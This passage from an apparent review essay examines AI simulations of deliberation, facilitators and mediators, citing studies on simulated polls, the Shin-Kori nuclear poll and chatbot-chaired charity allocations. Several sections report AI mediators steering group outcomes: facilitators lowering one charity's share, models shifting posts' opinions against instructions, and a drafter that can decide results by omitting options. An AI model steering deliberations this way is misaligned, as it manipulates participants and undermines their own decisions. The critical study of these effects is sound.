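Using a model to plan an event raises few of these problems. If a simulation suggests that participants in a session on housing will mostly discuss parking, the organisers can invite a transport planner. If the forecast is wrong, they have invited someone they didn't need, but the participants can still discuss whatever they like.

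Using a model to find missing arguments is also fairly safe, because an argument's merit doesn't depend on who thought of it. If a simulated resident objects that a new one-way system would slow down ambulances, the council can ask the ambulance service. But some objections are testimony, such as a claim that women feel unsafe at a particular bus stop. That claim needs to come from women who use the stop, and if a model writes it, the council has only a reason to go and ask them. Even a long list of simulated arguments may be incomplete.

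Cases where a model writes the text and people then approve it are harder to judge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes letting each participant challenge up to three clauses per round, with extra challenges for members of under-represented groups. If about 20% of active participants objected, the group would have to reconsider the text. A random subset of participants would review the final version before a full vote, which would count only if enough people took part. Rules like these could turn a model's draft into a group's own decision, as long as people read it. Few Habermolt users have corrected their agents, so organisers shouldn't treat silence as approval.

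All these uses assume there is an answer to forecast, but there may not be one if the group hasn't discussed the question. None of these critics makes the point in this form, but it seems to follow from their arguments. Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to defer to its nurses on whether software should listen in on their conversations with patients and write the notes, and the nurses have never discussed it. They might vote in favour in a secret ballot tomorrow because they are tired of paperwork. After a weekend with privacy experts they might vote against, and a mediator might get them to endorse a trial on two wards. The system could predict all three results correctly without identifying "the nurses' view", because they have no settled view apart from the procedure that would produce one. If it picks the ballot, it has made a choice that the nurses should have made. To defer to them,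 it would have to ask how they want to decide, or at least tell them that the answer depends on the method.

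## Whether simulated discussions end where real ones do

An organiser who tries out an assembly on simulated members needs them to reach roughly the same conclusions as real members would. A simulation can produce sensible arguments about a nuclear reactor and still end with the wrong majority, so researchers have to compare its results with those of real groups.

### Drift towards the model's own view

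In early simulations, agents' opinions tended to move towards whatever view the underlying language model already favoured. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) staged debates between persona agents playing Republicans and Democrats. A model wrote 40 life stories for each party, and the agents took turns discussing gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Before the debate and after each round, every agent privately rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. Some debates included an extra agent whose only instruction was "You are an American", to show how the model answered when it wasn't assigned a party.

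The extra agent hardly changed its ratings, and the partisans moved towards it. On every topic except illegal immigration it leaned towards the Democrats' view, so the simulated Republicans gave up much of their position. The partisans moved in the same direction without the extra agent, even when two Republicans talked only to each other. People in like-minded company often become more polarised instead. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an English experiment by Hobolt and colleagues (2023) in which this happened in groups containing only Labour or only Conservative supporters.

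The Republican-only debates show that the agents would have become more moderate whoever they talked to. Someone who saw only the mixed debates could have mistaken this drift for successful deliberation, because the parties also moved closer together in America in One Room.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model but kept the life stories the same. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 answers it had written in the role of a Republican. The fine-tuning took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. All the agents, including the Democrats, shifted towards Republican positions. In the strongest version, the extra agent's rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to 0.4. Whoever trains the model can therefore largely determine where a simulated debate ends.

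*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal et al., 2023) found that agents discussing factual questions were similarly pulled toward the truth. Ten agents exchanged short messages in pairs about claims such as "global warming is a conspiracy", and a classifier scored their opinions from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). When opinions were evenly spread at the start, the average ended at −1.33 for false claims and +0.52 for true ones. Even when all ten agents firmly believed at the start that global warming was a hoax, their average ended at −1.3.

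Chuang and colleagues also ran agents that never interacted and just gave their opinion ten times. These agents tended to drift towards the truth too, which suggests that messages between agents weren't needed to produce the consensus. When the researchers told agents to dismiss anything that contradicted their beliefs, much more disagreement remained. But that disagreement came from the instruction, and a forecaster would have to know in advance how stubborn to make each agent.

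Most political questions have no agreed answer, but simulated agents can converge even without one. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) found this in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, using the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, which asks whether a ship is still the same one after all its parts have been replaced. Starting from evenly spread opinions, 140 agents came to agree that the ship was the same when given that statement, and that it was different when given the opposite statement. The models were small, but the result suggests that wording a simulated question in only one way can mislead.

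The drift also conflicts with a standard mathematical model of how people influence one another, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. It assumes that each member repeatedly averages the group's opinions with his or her own original one:

$$x_i(t+1) = s_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-s_i)\,x_i(0)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is member $i$'s opinion after $t$ rounds, $w_{ij}$ is how much attention member $i$ gives to member $j$, with each member's weights adding up to 1, and $s_i$ is member $i$'s openness to influence, between 0 and 1. If three members start at 20, 40 and 60 on a scale of support for a tax, their opinions always stay between 20 and 60.

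According to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), agents from some model families do leave their starting range. Their behaviour fits the formula better if some other value, a hidden anchor, replaces the original opinion $x_i(0)$. With hidden anchors at 90, the three members could rise past 60. The theory of delegation described earlier similarly assumes that an AI representative is pulled towards its own starting guess.

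### How simulated Koreans answered a survey

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough comparison with real opinions. The researchers first checked whether persona agents' opinions matched those of real people before any discussion. They took 640 profiles of fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and asked each to choose between two policies on each of eight questions. They compared the answers with two national surveys of several thousand people each.

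Answers from their main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, were off by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups and were often far too uniform. Practically every persona preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave pay, but only 61% of the survey's respondents did. Just 11% of personas preferred tax benefits to cash for married couples and parents, compared with 56% of respondents.

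The personas were no better at showing which groups favoured a policy more. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between groups, such as men and women or younger and older people. The personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49 comparisons and reversed it in 51, with ten ties. For example, personas aged 60 or over were the least likely to prefer stronger environmental penalties to voluntary efforts, but real people of that age were slightly more likely than people under 30 to prefer penalties.

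Getting this wrong could distort a simulated discussion from the start. An organiser might expect older residents to resist penalties and younger ones to defend them, and then read a whole transcript of a disagreement that doesn't exist in the population.

Adding fictional life stories to the profiles didn't help. GPT-6-sol's average error per question was 41 points without any persona, 30 with basic demographic details, and 31 with the life story as well. This is consistent with the finding by Park and colleagues that long interviews improve predictions, because interviews contain a real person's words. The other five models had average errors of 23 to 31 points, and none matched the direction of group differences in more than 51 of the 110 comparisons. American personas did equally badly on a smaller set of US questions.

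### Six agents together and six agents alone

Jang and colleagues then put the personas into discussions of six, with three on each side according to their survey answers. Each agent spoke once in each of three rounds and could read everything the others had said. After every round, the researchers privately asked each agent which policy it preferred. For GPT-6-sol, seven of the eight questions had enough personas on both sides for a balanced discussion.

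Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. A group split three to three becomes unanimous if all three agents on one side switch and the other three don't. On five of the seven questions, the groups came close to unanimity, with an average of more than 5.5 of the six agents finishing on the same side.

Jang and colleagues tested whether discussion determined where the groups ended by rerunning the same agents in a "sealed monologue", where each agent saw only its own earlier turns. The agents could not persuade each other, yet the groups ended in almost the same place. On whether to put the environment before growth, an average of 5.7 out of six agents finished on the environmental side in both versions. Across the questions, the average difference between versions was within half an agent per group for five of the six models.

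A simulation without this control could mislead a council. The transcript might show two pensioners changing their minds after a bus driver makes a strong case for a congestion charge, and the council might print his argument in its leaflet. With the control, the council might learn that the pensioners would have changed their minds without hearing him. It couldn't learn this from before-and-after surveys or a closer reading of the transcript.

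Real deliberation seems to work differently. In the earlier polls that Fishkin and colleagues cite, people who received the information but didn't join the discussion changed little. Writing a few sentences alone produced most of the change in the agents.

The control doesn't rule out influence between agents. When nearly all six finish on the same side in both versions, the results can't differ much. On the most evenly divided question, whether to enforce environmental rules more strictly, an average of 2.50 agents favoured enforcement after a discussion and 1.95 after a monologue. Individual groups also differed more between discussion and monologue than between two runs of the monologue, by about a third of an agent on average.

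How far the agents move depends heavily on whether the prompt includes their own survey answer. In the main version it did not, and the model wrote each agent's text from only a profile and a topic. Human participants normally remember their own opinions, so some of the agents that seemed to change sides may never have held a position in the first place.

When the researchers added a line stating which side the agent supported to the first round, the share of GPT-6-sol agents that switched fell from 48% to zero. In the other models, it fell from between 40% and 49% to between 1% and 15%. Having the agent argue for its position in an opening speech worked about as well.

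The effect seems to come from what the agent has already written. In a separate set of discussions, no agent switched sides after arguing for its assigned side in an opening speech. When agents couldn't see their own turns during the final survey, 47% switched. Hiding the turns of another agent on the same side had no effect. Jang and colleagues can't say whether this is a kind of self-persuasion or the model treats the earlier text as an instruction.

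About half of the agents switch without the reminder, and almost none do with it. Real groups usually fall somewhere in between, and the simulation gives a forecaster no reason to prefer one setting to the other. An organiser who tried both until the result looked plausible would only reproduce her own expectations.

Good scores for a transcript are not evidence that its speakers influenced one another. Two other AI models, acting as judges, found that agents increasingly responded to one another's points, and the number of distinct reasons each agent had given rose from 2.3 in its first turn to 4.1 by the end. But the judges rated the sealed monologues at least as highly for justification, concern for the common good and respect. On most measures, they also rated discussions in which nobody changed sides as highly as the others, or higher. Human raters agreed only weakly with one another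 about how well the arguments were justified, so small differences in these scores mean little.

### The test against the Shin-Kori poll

In 2017 a South Korean state commission held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, after work on them had stopped. The organisers interviewed 20,006 people by phone and drew a panel from them, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases, records that they invited 500 people, of whom 478 came to the orientation and 471 took the final vote. The panel received a 70-page sourcebook, partly written by the two opposing camps, and met for three days in October.

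The commission released the records of the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could build agents from real respondents. They made 498 agents, matched to the panel by sex, age and initial opinion, and gave each one its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents chose a side, read a short summary of each side's arguments, chose again, and then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six.

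The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side. The last column shows how far each result was from the panel's final 59.2%.

| | Before information | After the briefing | After discussion | Final error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 15.0 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 14.2 |
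| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 28.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 16.2 |
| Forecast of no change after the briefing | | | 59.3 | 0.1 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of what the panel recommended. Their average error was almost 18 points. A forecaster who assumed that the discussion would not change the results of the survey taken after the briefing would have been wrong by 0.1 points. Assuming no change from the first survey would have given an error of 2.2 points.

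Much of the models' error was present before the discussion began. An organiser could exclude that error by starting from the real figure after the briefing and using the simulation only to predict how the discussion would change it. With Claude-Haiku-5.5, she would have added 2.2 points and been wrong by 2.3. The error would have been only about three points with GPT-6-sol or DeepSeek-V4.1, but over ten with GPT-4.1-mini and about 18 with GPT-6-luna or Qwen-3.8-flash. All six would still have done worse than assuming no change, and she couldn't have known beforehand which to trust.

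The no-change forecast did well here because the overall balance of opinion in the Korean poll happened to stay almost the same. On baby bonds in America in One Room, a forecast of no change from the first survey would have missed by 30 points. Researchers would need many polls to find out whether a simulation can beat this simple rule on average, but they should report the rule's error each time, since it is easy to calculate.

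The steady percentages also leave out undecided people, so they don't show how much opinion shifted. According to Jang and colleagues, 35.8% of the panel was undecided in the first survey and only 3.3% in the last. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming construction therefore rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting it from about 28% to 39%. Roughly a third of the panel took a side, and they split in nearly the same proportions as those who had already decided. In The Korea Times, Jung (2017) quotes the commission's chairman as saying that many people in their twenties and thirties changed their views.

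So "no change" was right about the balance between the camps but would have badly misdescribed what happened to people. The simulations did somewhat better on this point. When Jang and colleagues let agents reserve judgment, the undecided share fell during the poll in every model, and in five of the six it ended within six percentage points of the real share. The starting share, however, ranged from 11% to 67% across the models.

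It is also hard to tell from one percentage why people voted as they did. Most of the panel wanted to finish the reactors, but Power Magazine reports that 53.2% also wanted South Korea to reduce its reliance on nuclear power. A forecaster who correctly predicted the vote might easily have concluded that the panel favoured nuclear power in general.

### What the agents listened to, and what the models already knew

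As in the policy discussions, talking made little difference. The sealed monologues ended within nine points of the discussions in every model, and were closer to the real result in four of the six. Telling agents their person's real first answer brought the results closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents then stayed on the side they were given. The organiser would have got a more accurate forecast by using the first survey unchanged.

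Jang and colleagues also tested how much an argument's source mattered. They showed each agent a statement against its current position and changed only the label giving its source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched when the statement was labelled as their own last turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was labelled as an expert's, and 18% when it was labelled as another participant's. In every model, fewer agents switched for a fellow participant's statement than for an unlabelled one.

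The agents gave little weight to the kind of text that a discussion adds, which helps to explain why the discussions and monologues ended so similarly. People may also discount what strangers tell them, and the researchers had no human results for comparison. But few people would reverse their opinion because somebody showed them a statement they had never made and said it was theirs.

Another problem with using a famous poll is that the models may have learned the result in training. All six correctly said what the panel had recommended when asked directly. They still did badly in the simulation, so the usual worry that a model did well by remembering doesn't apply here. When a model answers in character, it apparently makes little use of what it would say if asked directly.

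To check, Jang and colleagues repeated the test with an invented name for the plant. No model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45.0% to 18.7%, and Claude-Haiku-5.5's from 36.9% to 20.3%. The real names had apparently made these models more accurate, perhaps through some memory of the outcome, so they might do even worse on a poll that was not in their training data. The summaries could still have identified the plant, because they mentioned real earthquakes and the original construction costs. Recording a forecast before a poll takes place would avoid this problem.

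### Whether better simulations would do better

A defender of simulation could object that Jang and colleagues' setup made it unlikely to succeed. Their agents knew five facts about each person. They read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each instead of a 70-page book, and spoke three times instead of meeting for three days with experts. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and did no fine-tuning. The discussions covered one country. These objections are all fair, but the other evidence supports some more than others.

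The objection about thin profiles is probably the strongest, because interviews greatly improved Park and colleagues' predictions and the released Shin-Kori records contain none. Still, the thin profiles contained some useful information. Where two groups in the Shin-Kori survey differed by more than five points, the models identified the more supportive group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. They did far worse in the policy survey, perhaps because the Shin-Kori profiles included political party and the policy survey's did not.

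However, simulated discussions may end differently from real ones even when the agents start with real participants' answers. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used agents to replay 100 group discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with the answer that a real participant had held before the discussion. In the main check, the agent groups reached consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 percentage points.

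The agents may have agreed more often than the people partly because about a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did. But the gap was the same size in 45 groups that Shao matched for participation. The human agreement rate ranges from 24% to 57% depending on how it is scored, but the agents agreed more often in every comparison Shao reports for both human and agent groups.

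Switching on reasoning made the groups even less like people, widening the gap from 34 points to about 44. When Shao changed the puzzle so that a model couldn't use a memorised solution, the reasoning agents agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. Solving a logic puzzle is quite different from discussing a nuclear reactor, and reasoning might help more with a political question, but it can't be assumed to close the gap.

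A longer discussion might not help much either. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates, agents changed their ratings most in the first round and very little after nine turns. Expert testimony and questions could still matter, since they would add new material. Newer models may not help, at least with starting opinions, where GPT-6-sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. Fine-tuning is more promising. Taubenfeld and colleagues show that it can make an agent hold a view consistently, and trained digital representatives reproduced people's critiques better than untrained ones. Chuang and colleagues recommend training on real human discussions, but the training data would have to include how those discussions ended.

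Some simulated groups have partly matched real ones. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, conclude that groups of language models can reproduce some of the outcomes of human discussions, but for different reasons. On puzzles like Shao's, the models followed the majority more often than people did, brought up less of the information that only one member had, and settled on an answer sooner. Similarly, in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), agents playing a repeated game on a network cooperated at realistic rates as a group but didn't behave like human players individually.

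Whether simulated agents need to deliberate as people do depends on what the forecast is for. If a council only wants to know the final vote, they don't need to, provided that past forecasts have been right often enough. But an organiser who wants to know whether a longer briefing would change the result needs agents that respond to the briefing as people would. If the agents reached the correct vote through a process unlike human deliberation, there's no reason to expect the simulation to show the briefing's effect correctly.

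At least one research team decided not to use the discussions it had simulated. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) studied how 748 people, in groups of four, chose a leader while ranking items for survival at sea. In early trials, discussions written by models developed in ways that the human ones never did. The researchers therefore gave the models transcripts of the real discussions and asked them only to evaluate the members.

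### Using simulated people to find arguments

Jang and colleagues suggest a more modest use, which is to have simulated discussions bring up arguments for people to consider. The agents gave varied reasons, and about three quarters of the agents gave reasons for both sides. An organiser who only wants a list of considerations doesn't need to know how many people hold each one or which side would win. But the surveys recorded opinions, not arguments, so Jang and colleagues couldn't check whether the agents' reasons were the ones real Koreans would give.

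Researchers have mostly studied the other use. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of simulated people and found that only 11 included any free-text answers, and only four relied mainly on them in their evaluation. They argue that fixed options hide unexpected topics and minority views, which an organiser looking for missing arguments would most want to see. They don't test whether free text from a model contains such views. Since the sealed monologues were just as well argued, it would also be worth checking whether six agents in discussion raise anything that one model wouldn't list if asked for objections.

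In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried the idea with real people, nineteen students at an American university who held a three-day assembly on how to make their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered and most already cared about the subject, so there were few sceptics. No university staff or local residents took part. The paper's title refers to a therapy technique in which an empty chair stands for an absent person. At an earlier assembly, students had tried to play absent people themselves and found it hard.

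During a one-hour session, four small groups of students drafted questions for a panel of experts while software transcribed what they said. After half an hour, GPT-4o used the transcript to invent three people, each with a short biography, whom the decisions might affect but whose views were missing. When a group picked one, the tool listed what that person might disagree with and what the students had overlooked, and could suggest a question for the experts.

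Several groups met an invented owner of a small local business, who worried about the cost of environmental rules. One student said of him, "he can't afford to care about it in that regard." Two of the groups included questions about small businesses in their final lists, worded much like the tool's suggestions. Groups left out most of the suggested questions, and students complained that some were too general or repeated what they already had.

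On average, the students rated the tool 6.16, apparently out of 7, for prompting more discussion of missing views, and 5.61 for usefulness. They also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability than before the assembly. But they had spent the day in other discussions and there was no control group, so Fulay and Roy don't attribute the change to the tool. Simply asking the students "who isn't here?" might have worked as well.

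The tool also produced the missing sceptics partly because its instructions required at least one of the three people to have little interest in sustainability. That was a sensible choice for a room full of enthusiasts, but the designers had already guessed part of what was missing, and in a less familiar setting they might guess wrong.

One student feared the tool could "stifle diverse voices" if organisers used it instead of inviting the people concerned. The student suggested presenting the output as points the group had missed, without the biographies, though others said the biographies made the problems feel real. Fulay and Roy didn't ask any local business owners or university staff whether the views attributed to people like them were accurate.

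## Whether a model in the discussion changes what the group decides

Suppose three friends have $100 to give away. On their own, they all settle on $40 for an animal shelter and $30 each for a food bank and an orphanage. With a chatbot chairing the discussion, they all settle on $50 each for the shelter and the food bank, and nothing for the orphanage. They agree completely in both cases, so a researcher who measured only agreement would conclude the chatbot made no difference. The friends might also think the chatbot made the discussion fairer, regardless of where the money went.

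Researchers therefore need to measure separately how a facilitator affects agreement, the decision and people's opinion of the process. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, measured all three in live discussions.

### Dividing real money among charities

The researchers, at Google DeepMind, recruited 879 participants online, counting some who took part twice, and put them in groups of three for three rounds. In each round, every member privately divided a budget among three charities. The group then discussed the split in a text chat for five minutes, and each member divided the budget again. The money was real and totaled $7,200. Groups whose members' final splits were closer together had more say in where it went.

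One experiment, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. All three received the same one-sentence instruction to help the group explore its options and agree on an exact split. The other experiment, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitator. The summarising facilitator recapped members' views and was told not to suggest figures. The "principles" facilitator watched for common problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and stepped in with a question or prompt. Every group tried each arrangement once, in random order.

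| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement score after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages per member (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "Felt heard" rating, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Global Fund for Women's share, compared with no facilitator | | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

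The agreement score is 100 if the three members divide the money identically and 25 if their splits match no better than chance. It is a different measure from the "group agreement" in the Habermas Machine study. Discussion increased agreement with or without a model, and neither facilitator made a significant difference. Groups with the principles facilitator gained slightly less on average than groups with no facilitator, although Parisi and colleagues describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive.

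A facilitator had little room to improve the outcome of this task. At least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in practically identical splits, and members knew that agreeing would give their group more influence. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a facilitator would affect a bitter dispute.

The decisions changed for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, which received a smaller share under both facilitators. Each charity came up in only one of a group's three rounds, so a 5.5-point cut in every group would have cost it roughly $115 of the $6,281 the experiment gave away. If a city used such a facilitator for its budget, far more money could move even if people agreed no more or less than before.

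This analysis was exploratory. Parisi and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect changes in agreement, not in the charities' shares. Nine charities and two styles gave 18 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance at the usual threshold (p < 0.05). Both results for the Global Fund for Women passed a much stricter threshold (p < 0.001), so the number of comparisons probably doesn't explain them.

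The researchers' method of comparison is a bigger concern. They compared the shares after discussion without subtracting what members had given beforehand, so some of the gap could reflect groups that already liked the charity less. Their statistical test also assumes independent observations. If they counted each member separately, three people who had just agreed on the same split would count as three observations instead of one. The finding needs to be replicated, with researchers naming the charity and the direction of the effect in advance.

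### Why people liked the facilitators

When asked to choose among the three rounds they had experienced, participants significantly preferred the facilitated ones, and many explained that the facilitator had included everyone. But in ratings given right after each round, they reported feeling about equally heard with and without a facilitator. Messages were also no more evenly spread among members with a facilitator, although the principles facilitator flagged uneven participation 277 times in 225 discussions.

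Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be a little harsh, because someone who writes only one message can still be glad that the facilitator mentioned it. But the abstract is too favorable when it reports greater trust in the process, because none of the published survey questions is about trust.

The models also took up a lot of the conversation. In the experiment that compared models, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. GPT-5 mini wrote even more. Participants preferred both to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less than half as much. If developers train facilitators on what participants prefer, the facilitators may become more talkative without improving the discussion.

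### How a summary could change the decision

Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators steer groups by repeating what members propose. When a facilitator restates an unusual split, the figures become an anchor, pulling later judgments towards them. The repetition can also make a passing remark look like a serious proposal.

In one of their transcripts, three members were dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had given 40% to each animal charity and 20% to the orphans. Another had given half to each animal charity and nothing to the orphans, but said they were happy to change. Gemini restated both splits and asked whether the group wanted to leave anything for the orphans. The first member then offered to raise the animal charities to half each, and Gemini formally proposed that split, with a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans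 as the alternative. About a minute and a half after the second member's remark, all three had agreed to give the orphans nothing.

The members seemed pleased, and they might have reached the same decision anyway, since the third member had already argued that plenty of organisations help orphans. Only a comparison with similar groups can show that anchoring changed the result, because a transcript shows just how it might work.

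But repeated summaries may not be the main cause. The Global Fund for Women's share fell more under the principles facilitator, which mostly asked questions, though the difference between the two styles may be chance. Anchoring also doesn't explain why the fund's share fell under both facilitators, since repeating an unusually generous proposal should raise a charity's share. Perhaps members who had to give reasons found it harder to defend a fund with a broad mission. In one unfacilitated discussion, a member called the fund "too vague". Researchers could test the anchoring explanation by randomly varying whether the facilitator may repeat members' figures.

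A facilitator's mistake can also steer a group. In another transcript, GPT-5 mini offered three ready-made splits before anyone had proposed one, and later calculated averages of the members' figures. One member wrote "40-40-20" and then explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity, but GPT-5 mini recorded 40 for that charity. Its final proposal gave the charity 21% instead of the correct average of about 14%, and took the difference from humanitarian aid to Sudan. Time ran out before anyone could reply, but a group in a hurry might well have accepted the proposal.

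### The Habermas Machine's two bias tests

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the Habermas Machine moved opinions by writing statements that leaned one way. They had placed every opinion and statement on a line from a plain yes to a plain no. For each group, they found the median opinion and calculated the fraction of the statements that fell on one side of it.

The first test was whether members moved further towards the majority when more of their group's statements leaned that way. The estimate was 0.058, with a standard error of 0.07. The second test, which used the virtual citizens' assembly, was whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side had more members change their view to "agree". The estimate was 0.11, also with a standard error of 0.07.

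Neither result is statistically significant, and the summary printed with the article concludes that the assembly's shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". The numbers don't justify that much confidence. A 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

$$0.058 \pm 1.96 \times 0.07 \approx -0.08 \text{ to } 0.20$$

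$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times 0.07 \approx -0.03 \text{ to } 0.25$$

Both intervals include zero, so neither test detected an effect. But both also include modest effects in the direction that steering would produce. Suppose 70% of a group's statements leaned towards "agree", instead of an even 50%. If both quantities in the second test are plain fractions, the estimate implies that about two more people in every hundred would change their view to "agree", and the top of the interval implies five. The assembly's five clearest shifts ranged from 5 to 15 points, so such bias could account for part of them but probably not for the largest.

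The tests would also tend to understate any effect. The positions on the line match people's survey answers only loosely, and random error in a measure usually makes its relationship with anything else look weaker. Every group also used the same machine, so if all its statements had leaned equally towards "agree", there would have been no difference between groups to connect with changes of opinion.

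A statement's position on a yes-or-no line doesn't show how it frames the question. One statement on asylum might support easier entry because the country has a duty to people fleeing war, and another because employers need workers. Both could sit at the same point on the line but lead the group to different policies. Tessler and colleagues found that 96% of the statements fell within the range of their group's opinions, which eases the concern about extreme positions but not the one about framing. A statement could also stay in the middle of the line while omitting the cost of housing new arrivals, even if that cost worried two of the five members.

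### The statement nobody proposed

The most serious omission may be a whole statement that the model never writes. In the earlier example of the voting rule, Ana and Ben ranked A over B over C, while Carla, Dev and Ewa ranked B over C over A, and B won. If the model had never written B, C would have beaten A by 3 to 2, even though all five members prefer B to C.

The members' preferences are the same in both cases, and the machine counts every vote equally and correctly, but the result depends on which statements are available. A might be a plan to keep a library open full time, B to keep it open three days a week, and C to close it. If nobody thinks of part-time opening, the group will recommend closing the library.

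In this example the drafter can't make every statement win, because A loses to both of the others. But when the results form a circle, the drafter can choose the winner by leaving out one statement. In the earlier group of nine, A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, so leaving out C makes A win, leaving out A makes B win, and leaving out B makes C win.

A model could change what a group decides without anyone intending it, by rarely writing a certain kind of compromise. The Habermas Machine reduces this risk by generating 16 candidate statements and letting members write critiques. Carla could object that the statement ignores part-time opening, and the model could then include it in a revised draft. But she has to think of part-time opening herself, and all 16 candidates may omit it because they come from the same model.

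The bias tests can't detect the problem either, because they cover only statements that members saw. Organisers could test for it by adding candidates from other models, or from the members, and checking how often one of them beats the original winner. If that happens often, even a fair voting rule is a poor safeguard.

### Small biases that build up

A bias too small to notice in one group could still matter if a model mediates many exchanges. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines how nine language models drafted or improved social media posts on 13 disputed topics. Although instructed to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, the models tended to shift the opinion expressed, usually in the same direction as one another. For example, Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to feminism and gun control but less favourable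 to atheism.

Asking a model for its own opinion doesn't reliably reveal this bias. The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with the bias in their edits. For example, the models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but tended to edit posts against it. The result suggests that telling a mediator to stay neutral isn't enough, although editing one person's post is a simpler job than combining five people's opinions.

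Tsirtsis and colleagues then calculated what such edits could do across a network. They start from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people repeatedly average others' opinions with their own original one. A language model now edits each opinion before others read it:

$$f(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

Here $x$ is the writer's opinion, $\nu$ is the position that the edits pull towards, and $m$ is between 0 and 1, with lower values meaning heavier editing. If everyone is equally stubborn, and everyone's influence on others adds up to the same total, the average opinion eventually moves by

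$$\text{final shift} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times \text{average bias of a single edit}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight people keep on their original opinion.

Suppose average support for a policy is 40 out of 100, and the model moves each post a tenth of the way towards 60. After one round of edits, the average post expresses support of 42. If people put only 10% of the weight on their original opinion, the formula multiplies this two-point bias by 4.7, and average support eventually reaches about 49. With a weight of 30%, it reaches about 44, and with 50%, it stays below 42. The bias grows because people adopt some of what the edited posts express, and the model then edits their new posts too.

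When 60% of users let the model edit every post in a simulation on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the final shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the average bias of a single edit. This is the largest ratio under those simulated conditions, so it isn't a forecast of what would happen on a real platform. The opinions were also simulated, and real users might reject an edit that changed their meaning.

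A group of five that meets for an hour has too few exchanges to amplify a model's bias much. The risk is greater in the proposal to combine a thousand residents' views in layers, where a model would write statements for each table, then for clusters of tables, then for everyone. If the model moved each statement a tenth of the way towards 60, an average of 40 would become 42 after the first layer, 43.8 after the second and 45.4 after the third. Nobody has shown that a mediator would add the same bias at every layer, but organisers could check for bias by comparing the final statement with the original opinions.

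The operator's instructions can also create a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied a feature on X that uses the Grok model to explain users' posts, testing it on 78 posts about abortion, half on each side. Most of Grok's claims about the anti-abortion posts supported the post's position, but only 35% of its claims about the pro-choice posts did. They traced the imbalance to one line in which X instructed Grok to give insights "challenging mainstream narratives". When they removed that line, the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. A public body that uses a mediator should therefore publish its instructions and test what each one does.

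### Newer trials of facilitators

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large trial, aimed to make facilitators less intrusive. A model wrote its own facilitation rules from transcripts and feedback from 432 people, and another 462 people then used the resulting facilitator. Both sets of people worked in groups of three on an open discussion, a negotiation over money and a choice of charity.

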